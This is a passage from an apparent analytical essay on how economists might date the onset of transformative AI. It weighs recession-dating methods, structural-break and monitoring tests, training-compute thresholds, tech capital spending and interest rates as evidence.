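All 1,028 classifiers fit the past equally well, so the past record alone cannot show which one to trust. Michaillat therefore hides part of the record. The algorithm takes the data up to the end of 1972, finds the classifiers that were perfect until then, and applies 34 methods of choosing among them. It scores each method on the recession of 1973–1975, then repeats the test for six later periods. The best method picks the classifier that had been quickest to reach certainty in earlier recessions. The worst methods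 pick those that had given the earliest first warnings, even though economists usually design such rules to be early.

To compare the algorithm with the committee, Michaillat simulated what the algorithm would have reported since 1978 if it had chosen its classifiers using only earlier episodes. Delays here are counted from the first month of the recession, so they are a month shorter than those in the table above.

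| | Average delay, six recessions since 1978 |
|---|---|
| Algorithm, first warning | 1.2 months |
| Algorithm, certainty | 4.8 months |
| Committee's announcement | 6.3 months |

The algorithm's first warnings are impressively early, but a fair comparison is between the date it reaches certainty and the date of the committee's announcement. By that measure, the algorithm is only a month and a half faster. In the recession that began in August 1981, it reached certainty five months after the committee's announcement. It would also have declared a recession in July 2024 that the committee never declared.

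### The danger of fitting a dozen cases

The algorithm had selected the classifier behind that false alarm in 1995 and kept it for almost three decades, during which it detected three recessions in a row before the committee announced them. Once Michaillat added the 2023–2024 slowdown to the data, that classifier was no longer perfect, and neither were about a third of the others. The replacement's lower threshold was 0.35 points before the slowdown. Its indicator then reached 0.47, so the algorithm raised the lower threshold to match. The new classifier assigns the slowdown a recession probability of zero, but only because Michaillat fitted it to that episode.

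In an earlier, harsher test, 5,797 classifiers had a perfect record over nine recessions on data up to 1977. Only 34% of them were still perfect after the two recessions of the early 1980s.

It is also easy to find a rule with a perfect record when there are few cases and many candidate rules. In *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, Sikand and Zhang (2026) combined 4,356 indicators with 2,500 thresholds, about 10.9 million pairs, and found 137,457 that matched all 12 American recessions from 1947 to 2021. They narrowed these to two, which signaled recessions about three months after they started. Those two avoided a false alarm in 2022–2025, which is better evidence than the perfect record, though from only one episode.

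Michaillat also treats the NBER committee's list of recessions as correct, so a "false alarm" is a signal during a period not on that list. A rule of this kind can signal a recession before the committee announces it, but nobody could have built the rule without the committee's list.

### Where the analogy fails

There is no such list for AI. The two past cases are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and a looser definition might add electricity and information technology. Historians disagree by decades or centuries about when each began, depending on what they measure. If two-thirds of the rules that fitted nine recessions failed on the next two, a rule that fitted two transformations would deserve very little trust.

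Recessions are a recurring state of the economy. Romer and Romer show that a regime-switching model, given only GDP growth, identifies nearly the same periods as the committee. It puts the American economy in the low-growth state about 14% of the time, for a little over three quarters at a stretch. Because recessions are short, mistakes about them are discovered quickly. The Sahm rule signalled a recession in 2024, and within a year or so it was clear that the signal had been wrong. A mistaken announcement of transformative AI could go uncorrected for a decade, because a temporary boom looks much like a lasting rise in growth until the boom fades.

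A recession is also easier to date than a rise in the growth rate, because it is a change in the direction of activity, whatever its level. (Payroll employment did not pass its pre-recession peak until May 2014, almost five years after the date the committee gives for the start of the recovery.) If output runs 100, 101, 102, 101, 99, the peak is clearly 102, and there is no need to estimate a trend. If annual growth instead rises from 2% to 3% after two years, output runs 100, 102, 104, 107.2, 110.4, with no peak to mark the change. Dating the change then requires estimating growth before and after the supposed onset and deciding whether the difference is more than noise.

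Romer and Romer have proposed a reform that would make the committee's method even less suitable for AI. They want the NBER to define a recession as a large, rapid rise in economic slack, meaning the shortfall of activity from its normal level. They argue that falling output means little in countries with low growth. Between 2012 and 2018 Japan had four episodes that might count as recessions on GDP alone, but unemployment did not rise in any of them. Normal growth was under 1% a year, so ordinary variation sometimes pushed actual growth below zero. The argument is a good one for recessions, but measures of slack deliberately leave out changes in normal growth, which are what a transformation would consist of. If AI tripled the economy's long-run growth rate while unemployment stayed at 4%, measures of slack would not show the change.

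The committee's procedures are more useful for AI than its statistics. It dates the onset separately from the announcement, so it can delay its announcement without recording the wrong month. It also consults several series and publishes its reasons. Its criteria of depth, diffusion and duration could describe an upturn as well as a downturn, and the 2020 decision suggests that observers could recognize a sufficiently extreme change within months. Romer and Romer also value having one arbiter, because it stops people from picking dates that suit their own agendas. This matters more for AI because the companies making the announcements have money at stake.

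### The panel that was to verify AGI

The closest thing AI has had to a dating committee came from a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the relevant clause through the companies' public statements. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. OpenAI's charter offered only a phrase about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The $100 billion profit test came from a later agreement that the companies never published.

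In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last only until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

The NBER's committee decides for itself when to review the evidence, but the panel could have acted only after OpenAI had made a declaration. Its task was to confirm or reject a claim about capability, and confirming it would not have shown when society began to change. If the profit test still applied, the experts would have been judging a company's earning power.

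The arrangement lasted about six months. In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On April 27 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a license through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect.

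OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed as much on September 3, 2026, at a briefing for the release of GPT-6 Astra. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes that exchange from the news site The New Stack and argues that AGI has become a marketing term.

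Brockman also suggested that future observers might date the arrival of AGI to Astra. They may well do so, but he said this while launching the product, and there was no longer a panel to check the claim.

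## Statistical tests for a change in trend

A statistical test for a structural break measures how surprising the later figures in a series would be if nothing had changed. It requires a series that behaved steadily for a long time, but no panel of experts or list of past transformations. It can show that growth changed, but not that AI was the cause. The right test depends on whether the analyst has a possible date for the break in mind, has to search for one, or wants a warning as new data arrive.

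### A date known in advance

Gregory Chow published the simplest test in 1960. It compares a series before and after a date that the analyst picks without looking at the data. To test for a change in average growth, the analyst computes one average for the whole sample and then a separate average for each part. Each time, the analyst adds up the squared distances between the observations and their average. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so what matters is how much better they fit. A common version of the statistic is

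*W* = *n* × (*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂) ÷ (*S*₁ + *S*₂)

where *n* is the number of observations, *S* is the sum of squares with a single average, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sums for the two parts.

Suppose annualized growth averages 1.5% over 40 quarters and 3% over the next 40, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in both periods. Then *S*₁ and *S*₂ are about 360 each, *S* is 765, and *W* is 80 × 45 ÷ 720, or 5. If average growth had not changed, *W* would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the analyst would conclude that growth rose.

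That conclusion holds only if the date came from outside the data. An economist could fairly test for a break at the end of 2022 because OpenAI released ChatGPT then, but not because growth seems to pick up there on a chart. Any noisy series contains stretches that look like an acceleration, and an analyst who picks the most striking one will find a "significant" break far more than 5% of the time.

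### Searching for the date

The sup-Wald test, which builds on work by Richard Quandt and Donald Andrews, allows for the search. The analyst computes *W* at every candidate date and keeps the largest value:

sup *W* = largest *W*(*t*), for *t* from 0.15*n* to 0.85*n*

The largest of many *W* values tends to be high even when nothing has changed, so a search over dates needs a higher critical value. For a single average, the 5% critical value rises from 3.84 for a date fixed beforehand to about 8.85 for a date found by searching. If the *W* of 5 in the example were the largest at any date, it would support a break there if the date had been fixed beforehand, but not if it had been found by searching.

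The search skips the first and last 15% of the sample because an average over a few observations is unreliable. This is a severe restriction for AI, because in a quarterly series that runs from 1947 to the autumn of 2026, the test could not find a break after 2014. Such a series has about 320 observations, and the rule excludes the last 48.

*The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) applied the test to monthly labor productivity in American durable-goods manufacturing from 1947 to early 2001. The model predicted each month's growth from the previous month's and allowed both the constant and the link between months to change. The largest statistic was 20.2, with an approximate p-value (the chance of a statistic at least that large if nothing had changed) of 0.16%. Hansen dated the shift to the mid-1990s, about 1994 in some series and 1997 in others.

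To search that close to the end of the data, Hansen had trimmed only 5% from each end. van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, checked whether this had exaggerated the result. He built 10,000 artificial series that resembled Hansen's but contained no break, and ran the test on each. With the 5% trim, the test gave false alarms almost 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The corrected p-value for Hansen's statistic was 0.97%, six times the original figure but still strong evidence of a break.

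This kind of resampling, known as a bootstrap, can make a significant result insignificant. In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tests a seven-parameter forecasting model of US GDP. The test statistic of 27 just exceeds the 1% critical value of 26.72, but a bootstrap gives a p-value of 10.6%. A result that barely exceeds a published critical value deserves little confidence until someone has checked it with a bootstrap.

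Economists also took years to recognize the productivity acceleration of the 1990s. Kevin Stiroh, with data to the third quarter of 1998, thought it too early to tell whether the long period of slow productivity growth had ended. According to research that van Norden reviews, economists and professional forecasters hardly changed their estimates of long-run growth until 1999, then raised them sharply in 2000. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that the improvement was mostly confined to computer manufacturing and partly cyclical, and he changed his mind only after several more strong years. Ray Fair maintained in 2004 that 1995 looked like a turning point only because it was a cyclical low. The declaration date therefore came four or five years after the onset, and some economists disputed it even then.

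### Several breaks and the margin of error around each

Growth may have changed more than once. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several unknown dates. In the simplest version, growth has a constant average within each period:

*y*ₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *e*ₜ, for dates *t* in period *j*

Here *y*ₜ is growth, *μ*ⱼ is the average in period *j*, and *e*ₜ is noise. The analyst chooses the break dates that minimize the sum of squared residuals. One way to do this is to find the best single break, split the sample there and test each part again, stopping when no part shows another break. Erber and Fritsche applied this method to data through 2003 and found American breaks in the third quarters of 1994 and 1998. Luca Benati reviewed such tests for the United States and several other economies and thought they gave surprisingly little evidence of breaks.

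An estimated date also needs a confidence interval. Bai derived one that, for a change in average growth with independent noise, reduces to

estimated date ± *c* × *σ*² ÷ *δ*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of growth, *δ* is the size of the change, and *c* is 7.7 for a 90% interval. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 3 points and rises by 1 point, the interval extends 69 quarters either way, or 17 years. If growth rises by 8 points, the interval extends only about one quarter either way.

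The length of the sample does not appear in that formula. More data help to establish that growth changed, but they do little to date the change, because only the observations around the break carry much information about its timing. By 2060, economists could be certain that productivity growth rose by a percentage point in the 2020s and still not know in which year.

Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller showed that Bai's interval misses the true break date too often when the break is small or moderate, and they proposed a wider one. For the GDP model in Hansen's lecture, the best estimate of the break date is the last quarter of 1980. Bai's 90% interval runs from 1979 to 1982, while the Elliott–Müller interval runs from 1981 to 2011 and excludes the best estimate. Hansen leaves open whether such intervals are too wide. The width seems appropriate in this case, since the bootstrap had found no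 convincing break.

The standard method can also misdate small breaks. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (Baek, 2020) simulated 100 quarters of growth with a break 30% of the way through. The break lowered annual growth by about 1.2 points, which is a large change for an economy but small relative to the quarterly noise. The standard method's estimates of the break date clustered at the beginning and end of the sample, and when the ends were trimmed, they clustered at the new edges. If the method finds a break just before the end of recent data, that date may therefore be an artifact of the method.

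Baek's remedy gives less weight to possible break dates near the ends of the sample, where one of the two averages is calculated from very few observations. For postwar US GDP growth, the reweighted method puts the break in the early 1970s in every sample period tried. The standard method gave dates from 1952 to 2000, depending on where the sample started and ended.

### Watching for a break as data arrive

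Detecting a break in the past two or three years requires a different test, such as the end-of-sample test Andrews proposed in 2003. It measures how far the latest observations, say the last eight quarters, lie from the predictions of a model that assumes no break. It then does the same for every earlier run of eight quarters. If only 4 of 200 earlier runs miss the predictions by as much as the latest one, the p-value is 2%. The drawback is that a more volatile economy also produces large misses, even if average growth stays the same.

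An analyst who repeats a 5% test every quarter will also collect false alarms. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by controlling how often false alarms occur over the long run. It keeps a running total that Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, write in essentially this form:

*C*ₙ = max{0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + (*x*ₙ − *μ*₀) − *k*}

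Here *x*ₙ is the latest quarter's growth, *μ*₀ is the old average, and *k* is an allowance, usually half the rise the analyst wants to detect. The chart signals a break when the total passes a limit, *H*. To detect a rise of 1 point from an old average of 1.5%, *k* would be 0.5. A quarter of 4.5% growth then adds 2.5 to the total, and a quarter of 1% growth subtracts 1. The total never falls below zero, so a run of bad years cannot offset a later acceleration.

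David Siegmund derived an approximation for the average wait before a signal:

average wait = (*e*^(−2*ΔB*) + 2*ΔB* − 1) ÷ 2*Δ*²

*B* is *H* ÷ *σ* + 1.166, and *Δ* is (actual rise − *k*) ÷ *σ*. When growth has not risen, *Δ* is negative and the formula gives the average time between false alarms.

Suppose that quarterly productivity growth, at annual rates, has a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the analyst accepts one false alarm in 400 quarters on average. The 3-point figure is illustrative, but American GDP growth varied by about that much between 1970 and 2018. With *k* at 0.5, *H* has to be about 26 points. If growth then rises by 1 point, *Δ* is 1/6 and the average wait is 42 quarters. For a chart designed to catch a rise of 8 points, *k* is 4 and *H* is only about 4.7, so a single quarter 9 points above the old average would set it off. After an 8-point rise, the average wait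 is about 2 quarters.

A fixed-sample test, in which the analyst collects a set number of quarters after a known date and tests them once, gives a useful comparison. For a false alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, the number of quarters needed is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *σ*² ÷ *δ*²

| Rise in annualized growth | Fixed-sample test | CUSUM, average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 56 quarters | 42 quarters |
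| 2 points | 14 quarters | 16 quarters |
| 3 points | 7 quarters | 9 quarters |
| 8 points | 1 quarter | 2 quarters |

The two columns measure different things, so the table does not show which method is faster. In both, the wait shrinks quickly as the rise grows, from a decade or more for a mild acceleration to a few months for an explosive one. In the fixed-sample test, doubling the rise cuts the wait to a quarter. For both methods, the time statistical offices need to publish the figures adds to the wait.

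These numbers are somewhat optimistic for a mild acceleration. The fixed-sample figure of 56 quarters applies only if the analyst tests for a rise alone and knows the old average exactly. Testing for a change in either direction takes 71 quarters. If the old average is estimated from 30 years of data, the one-directional test needs about 104. CUSUM waits vary widely. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, the wait averaged 31 observations with a standard deviation of 25. Their results also show that Siegmund's formula slightly underestimates the wait for large shifts, but not by enough to change the answer for 8 points.

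Nobody knows the size of the rise in advance. A chart designed for a 1-point rise would still detect an 8-point rise in about four quarters, so an analyst who has to choose one chart loses little by designing it for the smaller rise.

A change in trend can be detected much sooner when the data are less noisy. Van Norden calibrated simulations to Canadian output per worker, which grew 1.4% a year and had a quarterly standard deviation of only 1.7 points after the 1980s. To have at least an even chance of detecting a change, the end-of-sample test needed less than a year if the growth rate tripled, about six quarters if it doubled, and about five years if it rose by half. In these simulations the test used the true date of the break, which a real observer would not know.

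All monitoring depends on which period the analyst treats as normal. *Monitoring structural change in dynamic econometric models* (Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, 2005) extends the approach to regressions, using methods that start from a history period in which the relationship is known to be stable. If that period was a decade of slow growth, the test can signal a break when growth merely returns to its long-run average.

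### Models that switch between regimes

A regime-switching model does not look for a single permanent break. It assumes that growth moves between a few hidden states, usually one low and one high, each with its own average. Romer and Romer's example for recessions worked this way. The model estimates the averages and the chance of switching from past data, then updates the probability of each state every quarter. For the high state, the update has two steps:

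*q* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

new *p* = *q* × *f*ₕ ÷ [*q* × *f*ₕ + (1 − *q*) × *f*ₗ]

*p* is last quarter's probability of the high state, *a* is the chance that a high state continues, and *b* is the chance that a low state switches to high. *f*ₕ and *f*ₗ are the likelihoods of the new growth figure in the high and low states.

Suppose growth averages 3% in the high state and 1.5% in the low one, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in both, and each state has a 98% chance of continuing into the next quarter. If the probability of the high state was 20% last quarter, then *q*, its probability before this quarter's growth is known, is 21.2%. Growth of 4.5% is about 1.46 times as likely in the high state as in the low one, so observing it raises the probability to 28%. If growth had been zero, the probability would have fallen to 16%. One quarter changes the probability only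 a little, so it takes a long run of good quarters to make it high.

Using several series at once speeds up detection. James Kahn and Robert Rich built a model in which productivity and other variables share the same high-growth and low-growth states. It dated the American acceleration to 1997 and, by their account, would have detected it within about six quarters. But its later estimates changed sharply. According to van Norden, the New York Fed's September 2006 updates put the probability that the economy had been in the low-growth state early that year at well under 10%. By December 2008 the probability for the same quarter was well over 95%, and fifteen months later it was under 60%.

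A more basic problem for AI is that the model's states are based on past growth. Kahn and Rich's version assumed that any change from the growth of the 1970s and 1980s must be a return to the patterns of the 1960s. If AI pushed productivity growth to 10%, a model with states at 1.5% and 3% would give the high state a probability near 100%, just as it would for a repeat of the 1960s. An analyst could add a third state for transformative growth, but would have no past data to estimate it from.

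### A test for explosive growth

Some forecasts of transformative AI involve growth that keeps accelerating because each advance speeds up the next. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed a test for that pattern, though they designed it to find bubbles in asset prices. In its simplest form, the regression is

Δ*y*ₜ = *α* + *βy*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

where *y* is the series, here in logarithms, and Δ*y* is its change from one quarter to the next. If *β* is zero, growth does not depend on how high the series has already climbed. If *β* is positive, growth feeds on itself. With *β* at 0.02 and no constant, the growth rate itself rises by 2% each quarter (from 1% to 1.02%, for example) and doubles about every 35 quarters.

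An explosive episode might start and end at any time, so the test estimates *β* over every window above a minimum length and keeps the largest test statistic. To date the start of an episode, the analyst fixes the end of the window at each quarter in turn and finds the largest statistic over all possible starting points. The episode begins in the first quarter in which this statistic exceeds its critical value.

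An economy whose growth jumped from 2% to 10% and stayed there would be transformed by most definitions, but it would not be "explosive" in the sense used here, because the logarithm of its output would follow a steeper straight line. A break test would detect the jump within months, while the test for explosive growth might miss it. The explosive growth test could also give a positive result for a stock market bubble in AI companies, without any change in the wider economy. Its standard version assumes a series with almost no steady upward drift, which fits share prices better than output.

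### Gradual change, autocorrelation and revisions

Most of these tests assume that trend growth changes abruptly, from one quarter to the next. Technologies usually spread over years, as electricity did. If growth rises by 0.1 percentage points each year for two decades, a break test may find nothing, or it may assign a single date to a gradual change. Benati therefore modeled trend growth as drifting over time. But his 90% interval for current American trend growth was 1.6 percentage points wide, and a constant trend would have fitted inside the intervals for the whole period. Models with drifting trends are more realistic, but they make it even harder to tell whether growth has changed.

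The waiting times in the table also assume that quarters are independent. If strong quarters tend to follow strong quarters, each new figure adds less information. A fairly mild correlation of 0.2 between neighboring quarters would lengthen the 56-quarter wait to 84 quarters.

Data revisions can overturn a test's result. Van Norden reran the end-of-sample test on Canadian productivity figures as they stood in each quarter from 1990 to 2009. Revisions to four-quarter growth had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the first estimates. Strong evidence of a break in the first half of 1999 disappeared when Statistics Canada published a major revision of GDP in May 2002. Around 2001 and again in late 2006, the first-published data showed breaks that the final data did not. More often, a break became visible only after revision, sometimes years later.

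Even when van Norden ran the tests on the final figures alone, the evidence for a break appeared and disappeared as new quarters were added. Much of it appeared during recessions, when output per worker fell and the test could not yet distinguish a bad year from a slower trend. A recovery could mislead people looking for AI's effects in the same way, since a rebound in productivity also looks like a break at first.

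### An imposed date and an estimated one

Studies of AI often divide the data at a date that seems obvious from the history of the technology. Ziółko, Niedziałkowski and Szyma (2026), in *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle*, did this first and then used the data to choose a date. They examined the correlation between growth in American investment in information technology (IT) equipment and GDP growth, using quarterly data from 1995 to 2025. They compared an "AI Era" beginning in 2021 with a "Cloud Expansion" period from 2009 to 2019.

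| | Correlation before | Correlation after | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed split: 2009–2019 and 2021–2025 | +0.33 | −0.25 | 0.164 |
| Estimated break, third quarter of 2014 | +0.45 | −0.12 | 0.006 |

The change in correlation at the imposed boundary is significant only before correction for multiple comparisons. Its p-value is 0.041, which rises to 0.164 when multiplied by four, the number of comparisons made. The sup-Wald test put the break in 2014, more than six years before the supposed AI Era. A researcher who tested only the imposed boundary and did not correct the p-value could have attributed to AI a change that began well before that era.

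The 2014 date is not very secure either. The sup-Wald statistic was 9.69, not far above the critical value of 8.85, and Ziółko and colleagues did not run a bootstrap. As they acknowledge, the p-value of 0.006 is not independent evidence, because they chose the date to make the difference large. The years after 2014 also include the collapse and rebound of 2020, and two extreme quarters can dominate a correlation computed from 46 quarters. A weaker link between IT investment and GDP also would not show whether the economy is growing faster.

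In the same study, Ziółko and colleagues ran about 120 correlation tests across several series, time lags and eras. If there were no real correlations, about six tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the era-by-era correlations remained significant. Testing Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 19 kinds of indicator for transformative AI would raise the same problem. If each had one series and the series were independent, testing them all at the 5% level would give a 62% chance of at least one false alarm.

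## Computing power, investment and interest rates as evidence

Companies have to buy chips and build data centers before they can train a large AI model, and long-term interest rates depend partly on what investors expect incomes to be decades from now. Computing power, capital spending and interest rates can therefore change years before AI visibly affects output or jobs.

### Estimating training compute

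AI companies seldom publish a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. If they know the size of the model and of its training data, they can use

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. For each token, each parameter needs about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. If outsiders know the hardware instead, they can use

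training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A 65-day run on 16,000 chips performs about the same number if each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. When a company discloses none of these figures, outsiders have to guess the total from clues such as the model's price and speed.

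Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, compiled estimates of the training compute used for 123 milestone systems. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, roughly in line with improvements in chips, and about every 6 months afterward. Over ten years, the old pace multiplies compute by 64 and the new one by about a million. Epoch AI, the research organization that Sevilla directs, has since estimated that training compute for the leading models grows four to five times a year.

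This break is far clearer than any in the productivity statistics, but it marks the rise of deep learning, more than a decade before the release of ChatGPT. Using it to date the onset of transformative AI would be like dating electrification to the first power station.

Training compute also leaves out how much people use a model after training. The stock of working chips is more relevant to the onset date, because it limits how much work AI can do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world had the equivalent of 16 million Nvidia H100 chips in operation at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. The total assumes that chips begin operating three months after their sale, and a longer delay would lower it.

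### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Some legal rules apply to AI models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10^26, and California adopted the same figure in a 2025 law. Lawmakers chose these thresholds as proxies for capability, not to mark the arrival of transformative AI, but they are tempting as dates because it is clear when a model exceeds them.

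The trouble is that the same number of operations buys more capability every year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the reduction at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

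10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

operations after *t* years.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Operations today that would match a new 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

The computing power needed to reach the capability falls below the European threshold after about 15 months. To keep covering the capability, legislators would have to cut the threshold to a sixth of its level every year. But the largest training runs keep growing, so legislators who wanted to cover only the few most advanced models might have to raise the threshold.

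The sixfold figure is uncertain. An earlier estimate by Ho and other colleagues was about threefold, which would lengthen the 15 months to 25. The gains were also uneven. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a large share of them to the switch from an older network design to the Transformer in 2017–2018, an advantage that grows with model size. Another gain came in 2022, when developers corrected a mistaken rule for scaling up their models. Because of this unevenness, the average gain may not predict next year's, and gains measured on very large models may not carry over to small ones.

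Anthropic's recent models are an example of the drift. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates have typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage after the initial training on text. A reply to that post suggests that the strongest models, such as Claude Fable, may have used more. Even so, an observer who waited for models to cross 10^26 operations would have missed much of that year's progress.

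In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss instead, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A better algorithm lowers the loss even if compute stays the same, so a limit on loss would not loosen as algorithms improve, as a limit on compute does. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could therefore become much more capable with no change in its loss.

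Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A company could therefore reach the capability date before outsiders had any such model to test.

### What technology firms' spending implies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle provide most of the money for AI computing power. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up their capital spending.

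| Year | Capital spending, $ billions | As a percentage of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6 |
| 2023 | 150 | |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2 |
| 2026, forecast | 755 | 2.4 |
| 2027, estimate | 1,090 | 3.4 |

The percentages are rough because they compare the firms' worldwide spending with American output, and some of the money pays for things like warehouses. For comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. No company has issued formal guidance for 2027, but the 2026 forecast has held up. By October, the first four companies planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune, compared with $690 billion in Wachter and Wachter's table.

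Nobody needs a sup-Wald test to see that something changed in 2024. Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to make sense. In their model, the AI sector's output is

*Y* = *z*^(1 − *α*) × *K*^*α*

where *z* is productivity, *K* is capital and *α* is capital's share of income. A firm keeps adding capital until the last dollar only just covers its required return and depreciation. Because of the form of the equation, the amount of capital a firm wants is proportional to *z*. If productivity rises by a factor *m*, the firm wants *m* times as much capital.

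They assume that spending in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment and that AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year. The initial capital stock was then 155 ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion. To reach *m* times that amount and maintain it through 2027, the firms must spend

total spending = 620 × (*m* − 1 + 0.25 + 3 × 0.25*m*)

The first part, *m* − 1, is the expansion, and the rest replaces equipment as it wears out. Spending from 2024 to 2027, including an estimate for 2027, comes to $2,452 billion, which gives an *m* of about 2.7. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, *m* would still be about 2.4.

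A 2.7-fold rise in productivity adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030, because it applies to a sector that produced about 3% of output. The paper's much larger numbers come from assuming further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | Average addition to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points |
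| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 8.3 points |

Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty, and did not derive it from the investment data. Spending through 2027 supports only the moderate scenario, which falls far short of the tripling of productivity growth that Brynjolfsson and colleagues require. If normal productivity growth is 1.5%, even the scenario labeled "transformative" narrowly misses that standard. The moderate scenario is still much more optimistic than the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to total factor productivity over ten years.

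The companies may be wrong, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method identifies the boom that managers "believe has occurred". Firms overbuilt fiber-optic networks in the late 1990s, and they may be overbuilding data centers now. They may also be racing one another, with each expecting a market share that they cannot all win. To check this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity was still twofold for Amazon and sixfold for Oracle. Racing alone therefore does not explain the spending, but the companies could still share a mistaken view of the technology. The method could also underestimate the boom, since cautious managers or firms protecting a monopoly would invest too little.

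A more basic limitation for dating is that the model assumes the first boom happened before 2024 and that firms are responding to it. If they are building in anticipation of later advances, the boom so far is smaller than 2.7-fold, and the same spending is consistent with a future onset. The construction also raises GDP directly (AI investment accounted for about a fifth of American growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025) and can raise labor productivity through capital deepening alone.

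### The case for watching interest rates

Bond prices reflect the views of a much wider group than five technology companies. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in the future or not to live that long. Fewer people would then be willing to lend, and borrowers would have to pay higher interest. A tracker at Stanford University includes interest rates among its indicators of transformative AI.

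The formal version is the Euler equation, which describes a household deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it for a year:

1 = *β* × *s* × E[*u*′(*C*₁) ÷ *u*′(*C*₀)] × (1 + *r*)

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *β* measures patience, and *s* is the probability of surviving the year. *u*′(*C*) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who already consumes *C*, which falls as *C* rises, and E denotes an average over possible futures. In a common special case, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If growth, *g*, is certain, the equation then becomes

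1 + *r* = (1 + *g*) ÷ (*β* × *s*)

With *β* at 0.99, no risk of extinction and growth of 1%, the interest rate is 2%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 1% but there is a 10% chance of extinction each year, the rate is about 13%. A very high rate would therefore show that investors expected either very fast growth or a high risk of extinction, but not which.

In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues calculated how different beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive would affect the 30-year real interest rate. They assumed an 85% chance that transformative AI would bring growth of 30% a year and a 15% chance that it would cause human extinction.

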